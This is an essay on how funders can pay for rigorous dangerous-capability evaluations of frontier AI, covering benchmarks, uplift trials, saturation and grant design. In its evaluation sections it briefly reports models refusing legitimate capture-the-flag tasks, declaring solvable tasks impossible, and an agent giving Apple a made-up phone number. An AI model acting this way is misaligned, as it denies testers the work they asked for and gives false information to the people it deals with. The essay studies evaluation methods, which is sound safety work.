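# Which Funding Instruments Best Build a Science of Dangerous Capability Evaluation

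## What dangerous capability evaluation is and how it is paid for

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, things that could cause severe harm. Companies, government institutes and independent organisations run these tests on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The field is young, and its practitioners still disagree about what a good test looks like. Foundations, governments and AI developers fund the work through grants, long-term support, prizes, managed programmes and contracts. The choice of funding instrument affects which questions researchers take up and how carefully they answer them.

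Most of the tests concern four abilities. Under its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI tracks whether a model can widen access to biological and chemical expertise, assist cyberattacks, or accelerate AI research. The framework also describes long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

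Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gives two reasons for testing AI systems on AI research as well as on pathogens and hacking. First, systems that do the work of top AI researchers could make AI progress too fast for society to adapt. Second, skill at AI research is probably an early sign of skill at other research, including weapons development.

### Four kinds of test

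*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) divides tests of weapons and cyber misuse into automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. Automated assessments are either question sets or agent tasks, which differ enough to treat separately.

A question set is the cheapest kind of test. The tester gives the model a list of questions, and a program marks the answers. WMDP covers security-relevant knowledge of biology, chemistry and computing, while LAB-Bench covers skills biologists use in their work, such as designing protocols and reading tables and figures. Anyone can rerun the set on a new model for very little money. But a model's ability to answer questions about a procedure does not show that it can carry the procedure out.

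In an agent task, the model uses tools to pursue a goal. Cybench, for instance, consists of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden string. The hardest exercises take people days. Scores depend a good deal on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into prompts, tools and fine-tuning to get the model's best performance. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the tester put too little effort into elicitation.

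In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries, probe the model for dangerous help, and write up what they got. The result is a judgement that a question set would struggle to produce. For example, red-teaming of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 suggested that the model multiplies a researcher's output without producing truly novel insights. However, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team reports rarely include a baseline, so the reports do not show what the same motivated person could have done with a search engine.

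In an uplift trial, researchers give one group of people a model, leave a comparable group with ordinary tools as the baseline, and set both the same tasks. In a hypothetical trial where 10% succeed with web search and 25% succeed with the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley compared novices who had several frontier models with novices who had only internet search. The tasks tested biosecurity knowledge, so even a large difference would not show whether those novices could do the work in a laboratory.

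That gap concerns construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it claims to measure. By Coefficient Giving's standard, scores should track real-world performance. Uplift trials have a good claim to validity because they observe people performing tasks, but they need volunteers and a lot of time. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the March trial, was almost a year old by then.

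### From a score to a decision

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. What AI researchers call an evaluation belongs mostly to analysis, where an organisation gathers information about how likely and how severe a harm is. "Risk evaluation" is the next stage, in which the organisation compares that information with criteria it set during planning and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

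OpenAI, for example, set its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at the point where a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and it requires safeguards before releasing a model at that level. Its tests of ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, produced no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI still treated the model as High as a precaution and switched on the safeguards.

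Such arrangements are called if-then commitments. A developer promises a specific action, such as better security or a pause in training, if a model crosses a stated threshold. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly has signatories define risk tiers in advance. These commitments depend heavily on the tests, and Coefficient Giving doubts that the tests are good enough to support them. It wants tests on which a strong score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. In the ChatGPT agent case, for example, OpenAI had to decide without conclusive evidence either way.

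### Five ways to pay

Suppose a funder wants better tests of whether models can help someone make a pathogen. It could give a university team a project grant for a study the team has proposed. It could give an organisation core funding, which lasts several years and isn't tied to one project. It could offer a prize, either an inducement prize for whoever reaches a stated goal or a recognition prize for work already completed. It could start a managed programme and let a director pick teams, set milestones and stop projects. Or it could specify the work it wants and buy it under a research contract.

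| Instrument | Who chooses the problem | When the money arrives | Who bears the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | The researcher, sometimes within a topic the funder has set | Before the work | The funder |
| Core funding | The researcher or organisation, free to change course | Before the work, over several years | The funder |
| Prize | The funder (inducement) or the researcher (recognition) | After success | The researcher |
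| Managed programme | The programme director, with the teams | In stages, as teams meet milestones | The funder, until the director stops the project |
| Contract | The buyer | On delivery, or in instalments | The supplier at a fixed price; the buyer if it reimburses costs |

Real schemes often mix features of these categories. For example, a call for proposals, in which a funder invites applications on a topic it chooses, gives the funder more say than an ordinary project grant.

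Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, define grants as upfront payments for research output that nobody can fully specify in a contract. They argue that grants work best when the finding is worth more to society than its producer could earn from it and nobody can describe the solution in advance. Early exploratory science usually meets both conditions. For example, the US National Science Foundation gave a young Ronald Rivest a grant for "concrete computational complexity". The money helped produce the RSA algorithm, which nobody could have specified in a procurement contract and which made secure internet commerce possible.

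A prize needs much more in place at the start. Netflix offered $1 million in 2006 for a better recommendation algorithm and drew over 2,000 teams, far more than a grant panel could have supported. It had a large dataset to hand out and could pick the winner by a single number, prediction error. Contracts also need a goal that the buyer can specify, or the buyer and supplier cannot agree on whether the supplier has delivered. Azoulay and Li see defence as the natural setting for contracts, because it has one large customer that knows what it wants and can penalise failure.

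*Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) describes the same contrast as push and pull. Grants push researchers in a broad direction by lowering the cost of work, while prizes pull them towards a result the prize-giver values. Prizes work when success is recognisable. The criterion for winning the Wolfskehl Prize, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, was clear from 1908, when the prize opened, until Andrew Wiles collected it in 1997. But prizes leave researchers to finance themselves until they win, which rules out people without savings or a salary.

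Only some dangerous capability evaluation work can be specified well enough in advance for a contract. A funder could contract for an uplift trial on a particular model, with 200 novices, by June. Finding out whether scores on cyber exercises predict real-world harm would not suit a contract, because nobody yet knows what a satisfactory answer would look like. Other cases fall in between. A funder could easily offer a prize for a benchmark on which every current model scores below 10 per cent, and would get one, without learning whether the benchmark measures anything dangerous. A goal that fits in a sentence is therefore necessary for a prize or a contract, but far from sufficient.

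### What keeps a grantee honest

The obvious weakness of a grant is that the funder pays before seeing the work. Carnehl and colleagues distinguish the problem of hidden information, where applicants know more than the funder about how good their ideas are, from that of hidden action, where the funder cannot observe how grantees spend their time.

Peer review only partly addresses hidden information. Adda and Ottaviani show that when reviewers judge less accurately, more weak applicants find it worth applying, so the average quality of the pool falls. Dangerous capability evaluation seems especially exposed to this problem because it lacks settled standards.

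For hidden action, the usual remedy is the prospect of another grant. Carnehl and colleagues set out a model by Maurer and Scotchmer in which a researcher gains a private benefit *v* from each grant (reputation, career advancement), pays an effort cost *κ* for actually doing the work, has a fundable idea in any later period with probability *λ*, and discounts the future at rate *r*. The funder renews only those who delivered. A researcher who shirks gets *v* once. A researcher who works gets *v − κ* now, plus future grants worth *(λ/r)(v − κ)*. Working is the better choice when

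*λ ≥ rκ / (v − κ)*

With *v* = 10, *κ* = 4 and *r* = 0.1, the researcher works if they expect a fundable idea in at least one period out of fifteen. If the effort cost *κ* rises to 8, the threshold rises to two periods out of five. Rigorous work generally takes more effort than quick work, so in this model a funder that wants rigour has to offer its grantees better prospects of future funding.

The model assumes that the funder can tell afterwards whether the researcher worked, and that losing the grant would hurt the researcher. Carnehl and colleagues point out that researchers can often turn to another funder. AI researchers can often take a well-paid job at a developer too, which further weakens the threat of losing a grant.

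Having to renew a grant can also make researchers timid. In a model by Manso, a funder that wants people to choose a risky project over a safe one has to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. For an evaluator, the safe project is plausibly another question set, while the risky one is a long uplift trial that may find nothing. Longer grants alone may not be enough to encourage such trials. In a survey of American professors, Myers and Tham found that longer grants encouraged riskier projects only among researchers with long-term job security.

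Funders can be this tolerant because they support many projects at once. Azoulay and Li imagine 200,000 projects to cure cancer, each costing $1 million and unlikely to succeed. If each has a one in 100,000 chance, the chance of at least one success is about 86 per cent. (The chapter prints a chance a hundred times smaller for each project, which would lower the total to about 2 per cent.) Funders of AI evaluation have far fewer projects, so they get less of this protection and have more reason to care about each one.

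### How economists find out what funding does

To measure the effect of a grant, a funder needs to estimate what the researchers would have done without the money. It learns little from counting their papers, because good researchers publish anyway. The studies in later sections use four main designs to make this estimate.

A matched comparison pairs funded researchers with unfunded ones, or with people funded under a different scheme, who are at the same career stage, work in the same field and have a similar record. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso used this method to compare scientists on the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's flexible funding with similar scientists on ordinary federal grants. The method can't account for differences that aren't recorded. If the institute picks bolder people, the effects of their boldness will look like effects of its money.

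Difference-in-differences estimates a funding programme's effect by comparing the change in a field that received it with the change in a similar field that did not. Suppose annual papers rise from 100 to 160 in the funded field and from 100 to 130 in the other. The estimated effect is 60 minus 30, or 30 papers a year. This works only if the two fields would have grown by the same amount without the programme, which is hard to argue for AI evaluation at the moment because few fields have grown like it.

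Regression discontinuity compares applicants who scored just above a funding cut-off with those who scored just below it. The two groups are much alike, so later differences between them probably come from the grant. Howell applied this method to a US Department of Energy programme for small firms and found that an early award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. The estimate applies to applicants near the cut-off and may not hold for the strongest ones.

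In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the money, which removes systematic differences between the groups at the start. Azoulay and Li suggest a version that funders might accept, in which they screen out the weak applications and then draw lots among the rest. Few funders have tried it. These trials also need many participants, because a few outstanding results account for much of the value of science.

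Even an accurate estimate of how much a grant helped its recipients can mislead about how much it helped the field. If two teams have the same idea for a benchmark and a grant lets one publish first, that team benefits a lot, but the grant adds very little to knowledge because the other team would have published the same idea later.

Economists mostly measure research by counting papers, citations and patents, and Azoulay and Li concede that most such measures lack qualities a good metric needs, including resistance to manipulation. These counts suit evaluation work especially badly. A test of biological weapons capability may be too sensitive to publish, and few evaluators will patent anything. Citations favour benchmarks that other researchers find easy to run. None of the three measures whether a test is valid, whether a developer changed a decision because of it, or how soon it reached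 saturation, the point at which models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Use in real testing would be a better measure. For example, the British and American AI safety institutes ran LAB-Bench and Cybench on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

Most of the causal evidence comes from biomedicine, defence and energy. Its findings about incentives should apply reasonably well to evaluators, who also need salaries and renewed funding. The evidence on timing is less applicable because medical research can take decades to reach a patient, while an AI benchmark can be obsolete in a year.

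### Who pays in 2026

Foundations pay mainly through grants, but some have turned to prizes. In October the non-profit SFC offered $5 million to $20 million in prize money to AI laboratories that help check each other's safety before deployment under an independent supervisor (Yang Liang, 2026, *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*). The investor Jaan Tallinn is providing at least $5 million of the money.

State institutes do much of their testing themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release and maintains Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. In July the US National Institute of Standards and Technology unveiled a programme that grades models on exclusive test data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Regulators have also begun to buy evaluations, and the European Commission does so by public tender.

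Developers pay for their own testing and contribute to other people's, often in kind. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits per grant. Anthropic has started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its conditions, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a pilot programme that looks much more restrictive.

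Garcia and Siegel Singh, in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), complain that safety claims still rest entirely on tests run by companies or by vendors the companies choose. This describes the private market fairly, but "entirely" is too strong given what the state institutes do. They want a federal clearinghouse, funded by opt-in industry fees, to accredit auditors and assign them to companies.

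## How evaluation research becomes shallow

A funder can pay for a test of dangerous capabilities that is published and widely cited, and still learn almost nothing about risk. This can happen without anyone cheating, because researchers, reviewers and AI developers each do what is sensible for them. The result is benchmark-chasing, which is research that creates benchmarks or raises scores on them because such work is easy to publish, whether or not the scores inform a decision about risk. A benchmark here means a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

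### The life of a benchmark

A small university team might want to know whether models could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. The direct test is to put amateurs in a laboratory, which takes most of a year and a lot of money. The team could instead write 300 virology questions in a few weeks, run a dozen models on them and submit a paper. A doctoral student who needs publications will probably choose the questions.

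Many researchers make that choice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) searched six leading AI conferences for papers that introduced language-model benchmarks, and found more of them every year. Many of the researchers also saved effort on the questions: 42.6% of the papers reused data from existing benchmarks, and 31.2% used a language model to generate some of the questions.

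Next, developers cite the benchmark. A company launching a model wants scores that customers recognise, and the benchmark's creators are happy to supply them for the publicity. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counted 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between 2022 and 2025. The launch announcement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens with a series of benchmark scores, including 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test.

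Once rival developers compare themselves on a benchmark, they have a reason to train for it. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to optimise for. Some benchmark platforms are also used for training. Test questions also leak into training data, directly or as close paraphrases. Scores therefore rise partly because models have improved and partly because developers have fitted them to the test, and an outsider who sees only the score can't tell how much each contributed.

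Eventually the benchmark saturates. Akhtar and colleagues measure this by taking the five best models and comparing the gap between first and fifth place, *s₁ − s₅*, with the standard error *SE* of that gap, which is roughly how far it could move by chance:

*S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)*

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the standard error. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, they calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, so a test with 400 questions counts as having 20. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth 86%, the standard error is about 10 points and *S* is about 0.86, which they class as high saturation. If the fifth model scores only 70%, *S* falls to about 0.07.

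Of the 60 benchmarks examined, 29 scored 0.7 or more on the saturation index. Of those over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, against 42.9% of those under two, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, although the formula partly guarantees this, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. The index also can't distinguish five models bunched at 95% from five bunched at 20%, so the 29 include some tests on which models are stuck at low scores.

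At that point somebody publishes a harder benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues list five well-known families of tests that gained successors within two years. Researchers could repair the old test instead, but the old scores would no longer be comparable and they would have to rerun every earlier model, while a new benchmark also gives them a new paper.

In the virology example, nobody has yet found out whether an amateur could grow the virus. When models fail a test that is easier than the real task, the failure is reassuring. A pass is alarming only if someone has shown that the score tracks real ability. If nobody did that work while the test was hard for models, a passing score gives no good reason for either reassurance or alarm.

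None of these studies asked researchers about their motives, so the account of incentives is an inference from what people publish. The problem is stopping at benchmarks, not using them. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation of a valid test can be good news, because it means models have mastered the task. A shared test also lets many teams compare their work easily.

### What 445 benchmarks had in common

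Bean and colleagues examined how often authors check that a benchmark measures what it is meant to. They started with about 46,000 conference papers, the most recent from 2024, and used keywords, automated screening and manual checks to narrow them to 445 that introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine specialists then answered the same set of questions about each paper.

Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they meant to test, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence for construct validity, and even an argument that the tasks resembled real work could count. Only 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of most published rankings could not tell whether a model's lead was due to chance.

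Convenience sampling, the use of whatever questions were available, played some part in 27.0% of the benchmarks. It can distort results in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is weak evidence of how the model handles awkward numbers.

These percentages are somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. More importantly for dangerous capabilities, the review leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, and it would have missed anything a government institute keeps private. The people who build those tests have stronger reasons to care about validity, because a release decision may depend on the result.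 They also face less outside scrutiny, and the review can't show which of these differences matters more.

### When the model never tries

Even well-chosen tasks give a misleading score if something goes wrong during the test. The UK AI Security Institute looked for such faults in its own tests, in which nine models each made ten attempts at each of 71 private capture-the-flag tasks. This produced 6,390 transcripts, which are complete logs of the attempts, including the model's comments, its tool calls and their outputs. The headline result looked unremarkable. Newer models solved more tasks, and the newest model from each of the two developers solved 55% of them at least once.

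Staff then read a sample of the failures and searched the logs for patterns. One model had refused the task in about 30% of its attempts. It kept submitting an apology instead of the hidden string, and called the submission tool some 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Anyone who saw only the pass rate would have counted those refusals as failures to hack.

Other faults were subtler. Three models used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages. On unsolved tasks, they often declared the problem impossible or started giving the user instructions. Two models that can reason at length before answering hardly did so, even though the testers had chosen the highest setting.

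All of these faults lower scores, which is the wrong direction for a safety test to err in. The institute doesn't know how many more tasks the models would have solved without them. It calls the results preliminary, and its more detailed scans covered only a fraction of the transcripts. Still, the checks were cheap, at about £30 to scan 90 transcripts for a given behaviour. A team can publish a pass rate without running them, and readers would not be able to tell.

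### Errors in both directions

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate and understate ability at the same time. They overstate it because their tasks are tidy and easy to train on. In software, for example, project maintainers would reject many solutions that pass a benchmark's automatic checks. Benchmarks understate ability when an agent fails because of an irrelevant obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA, or when the budget is too small. Anthropic spent about $20,000 to have its models write a single C compiler (a program that turns code into something a computer can run), which is too expensive to repeat across a benchmark's hundreds of tasks.

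Benchmarks also usually report average performance, but much of the risk depends on the model's best attempt, because an attacker who can retry needs to succeed only once.

Their alternative is the open-world evaluation, in which researchers give an agent one long, messy, realistic task, remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and read the logs closely. In their first, an agent had to build an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It built and submitted a simple breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The project cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and almost all the rest was spent on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied.

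People stepped in five times, but only once because of the agent's own mistake, when it lost track of some login details. The logs also showed problems that a pass mark would have hidden. The agent had given Apple a made-up phone number, and the finished app had a sound switch that did nothing.

This is good evidence that an agent *can* do something, but poor evidence of how often it will. It also can't rank models, because results may vary more between runs than between models. A failure is even harder to interpret. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limits and recommend the method as a complement to benchmarks, which seems right.

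Dangerous capabilities are also harder to evaluate because realistic tests can cause serious harm. Submitting another breathing app to Apple for review does little harm, but nobody should test an agent on a working hospital network or ask volunteers to make a pathogen. Evaluators need a harmless substitute that is still close enough to the real task.

### Virology on screen and in the laboratory

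The most instructive comparison so far comes from virology, because researchers there have run tests with question sets, novices at computers and novices at a laboratory bench.

The models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol design and troubleshooting, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Access to models also raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% in a computer-based trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5. The models made no clear difference on one of the trial's benchmarks, which asked for long answers about virology.

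Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and frontier models with the developers' safety filters off. Participants worked without instruction on tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

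The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial doesn't show that the benchmarks were false alarms. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few people finishing, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. Some secondary results suggest that models helped. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks after the fact, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task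 about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results are consistent with a modest benefit or none, but not with a very large one.

The benchmark scores carried over poorly because specialists write benchmark questions in technical language that novices don't know to use, and novices can't always spot a wrong answer. Models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and participants who relied on them ordered the right materials no more often than the control group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to copy than to describe. People more skilled at using the models might have done better, though. Participants had four hours of training with the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image.

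A high score on a question set shows that a model can supply expert knowledge when someone asks as an expert would. The computer-based trial shows that novices can get some of that knowledge from a model, and the laboratory trial tests whether they can use it. But Hong and colleagues didn't ask participants in the laboratory trial to equip a laboratory, obtain materials or join the steps into one continuous project, and they warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

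Developers had also moved on to newer models by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, so the rigorous evidence no longer described the frontier. The quick evidence covered frontier models but showed little about real-world ability.

### A two-year grant and a fourteen-month test

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly a benchmark can saturate. It is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. The best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025, according to 量子位's Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, fourteen months after it opened.

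Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, have risen faster. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that frontier models scored under 1% when the test launched in March. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The 30-point difference shows how much elicitation can affect scores.

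Suppose a team wins a two-year grant to build a benchmark and spends eight months writing, checking and publishing it. If the benchmark lasts as long as Tier 4 did, it saturates in month 22. On publication day, the team starts planning a laboratory trial to find out what the scores mean in practice. Suppose the trial takes six months to prepare and then runs at the pace of Hong and colleagues, who took almost eight months from their first session to their paper. The team won't learn until month 22 whether its benchmark predicts anything, just as the benchmark stops being useful. If scores climb as they did on ARC-AGI-3, the best model will already score 70% in month 16. Validation therefore has to start when work on the benchmark does, before anyone knows whether the benchmark will be widely used.

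Making a test harder at the start helps less than one might hope. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that frontier models score between 0.1% and 10% when a benchmark launches. FrontierMath's Tier 4 met that standard and still lasted only fourteen months. Keeping problems private doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will last either. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear benefit from private test sets, though only four of their 60 benchmarks had one. Most Tier 4 problems were unpublished. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 private problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro did no worse on the other 20, so the rise in scores looks like real mathematical progress.

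Speed also reduces accuracy. In May 2026, ten months after Tier 4 opened, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The June correction addressed errors in 42% of them. In Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it fixed twelve problems and removed seven, leaving 43. The benchmark had these errors even though it was well funded and expert mathematicians had written and vetted it. Scores from before and after the correction aren't directly comparable, so the climb from 5% to 97.6% is only approximate.

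Neither test measures dangerous capabilities. Mathematics and abstract puzzles are unusually easy to score and train on, and hands-on laboratory skill may well improve more slowly. Hacking looks closer to mathematics, as the perfect score on ExploitBench suggests. Kapoor and colleagues also quote Anthropic's admission that its Mythos Preview model saturates many of the company's most concrete, objectively scored evaluations.

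*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested models on 68 problems that nobody had solved, with a computer to check the proofs and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and four other models solved none. Evaluators could perhaps do something similar in cybersecurity by having models look for unknown flaws in real software. Biology has no comparable stock of unsolved problems whose answers a computer can check safely.

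### Marks of rigorous work

Six things distinguish rigorous evaluation from benchmark-chasing, and a funder can check for most of them.

- Validity. A laboratory trial checks directly whether a score tracks real-world ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out a cheaper statistical check: tests of the same ability should agree with each other, and agree less with tests of other abilities. If two virology benchmarks both follow a mathematics benchmark just as closely, they are probably measuring general ability.
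- Difficulty that lasts. The test should still separate models when someone needs the answer, whether because it is very hard or because its authors keep adding new tasks.
- Adequate elicitation. Testers should read transcripts, fix refusals and broken tools, and report whether a larger budget or better tools would raise the score.
- Statistical precision. With 43 problems, a model that scores 50% on Tier 4 has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. People are harder to come by than questions. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10%, a trial like that of Hong and colleagues would need about 430 people in each group.
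- Replication. A second team should get much the same result from the same model. This is also how errors in the test itself come to light.
- Use in a decision. Some developer, regulator or government should be prepared to act differently depending on the result, as OpenAI does when a model may have crossed its threshold for biology.

These marks can conflict. Publishing the tasks makes replication easier, but it also lets developers train on them. A large laboratory trial does well on validity and precision, but its subject is out of date by the time the paper appears. A project that achieves three or four of the six may be well worth the money if the funder knew beforehand which ones it was paying for.

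## Calls for proposals and the direction of research

A funder that would rather pay for a laboratory trial than another question set can ask for one in a call for proposals. The request is only worth making if it leads some researchers to do work they had not already planned, since otherwise the funder supports research without changing its direction.

### From a published topic to an award

Coefficient Giving's 2025 call on AI capability evaluations followed the usual stages, starting with a long description of the work the funder wanted. Researchers replied with an expression of interest, a form meant to take at most an hour, and the funder aimed to answer within three weeks. Successful applicants then wrote a full proposal, which the funder expected to take two to six hours. If the proposal was successful, a staff member investigated the grant, and the applicants could still revise their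 plan and budget with that person.

Suppose a university group that looks for flaws in web browsers reads such a call. Some members might work on an idea from it without applying. Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, encouraged this when it announced the call. If the group does apply, it has to read about AI agents, find collaborators and perhaps run a pilot. The investigator might then persuade it to test whole attacks instead of single steps. Ajeya Cotra, who ran an earlier call for the same funder, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that she liked to work with researchers on the version of their idea that best served her goals. The group receives the money only after all this, and can then hire people and finish the work.

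So a call can change research well before anyone wins a grant. But it also attracts groups that were already heading towards the topic, and economists who study calls struggle to distinguish these from the groups that the call redirected.

### The price of a small change of direction

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change topic. He used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research and regularly publishes calls on topics it wants to promote. Myers measured how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier work, then looked at how the chance of applying varied with that similarity and with the money on offer.

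According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), larger budgets attracted more applicants, but similarity between a scientist's work and the topic had a much larger effect. The effect of being in the top percentile of similarity was roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile. Interest therefore falls steeply even among scientists who are closer to the topic than most of their colleagues. The pattern held in more elaborate models that allowed for differences between scientists and for how applicants weigh their competition.

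Myers concludes that moving a scientist even to a marginally different topic takes a substantial amount of funding "in expectation", meaning the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of getting it. A $1 million grant that one applicant in five wins is worth about $200,000 to someone deciding whether to apply. A funder that wants to attract scientists from more distant topics therefore has to offer larger grants or better odds.

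This sounds like an argument against targeted calls, but Myers also found that more productive scientists pursue them, and that this may more than offset the extra cost. To see how, imagine that a targeted project costs 20% more than an ordinary one and that the people who win it produce 30% more. The funder then gets about 8% more research per dollar, on a topic it chose. (These percentages are made up.)

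Switching topics is probably easier in AI evaluation than in biology. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment and years of new expertise, while a machine learning researcher who moves from a coding benchmark to a hacking benchmark keeps most of the same tools and can start quickly. Moving from benchmarks to uplift trials is much harder, because the researcher has to recruit volunteers, find a laboratory and learn how to run an experiment on people. If scientists mostly respond to calls that resemble what they already do, a call that welcomes both kinds of work will receive many proposals for benchmarks.

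### Winners, losers and people who never applied

Myers studied who responds to a call, while Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, studied what happens to people's research afterwards. They followed grant winners, unsuccessful applicants, and comparable scientists in the same fields who never applied, before and after a set of calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. They measured how similar each group's research was to the call, then compared the changes using a matched difference-in-differences design.

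Applicants moved towards the topic of the call more than non-applicants did. But winners and losers moved at similar rates, with no significant difference between them. Differences in productivity after the call don't explain the result.

This shows how much the estimated effect of a grant depends on the comparison group. Suppose all three groups start with a similarity score of 30 out of 100, and winners end at 40, losers at 39 and non-applicants at 33. The estimated effect would be seven points if a study compared winners with non-applicants, but only one point if it compared them with losers.

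The unsuccessful applicants may have moved into the topic for at least three reasons. Preparing a proposal may have drawn them in, which would be an effect of the call. They may have applied because they were already moving that way, in which case the call did not change their direction. Or they may have taken the same proposal to another funder, in which case funding mattered, but not this foundation's. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have separated the effect of the call from the selection of people who answer it.

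Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, used statistical matching on 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience to pair people whose grants had aims set by the funding agency with people who had proposed their own. They sorted each person's publications into topics based on which papers cite each other, then compared the mix of topics before, during and after the grant.

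Researchers on thematic grants changed their focus more than the others, but both groups tended to move back towards their original interests after their grants ended. Thematic funding also didn't make anyone's research more diverse, so there is little sign that these researchers gained a lasting second interest.

*Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, a study by the Research on Research Institute, addressed nearly the same question in Norway and Switzerland. It found no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger or more abrupt changes of topic than other grants. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant did have a more distinctive focus. But the study looked at everything the researchers published, and a researcher who publishes two papers on the funder's topic and eight on the usual one has not changed direction very much.

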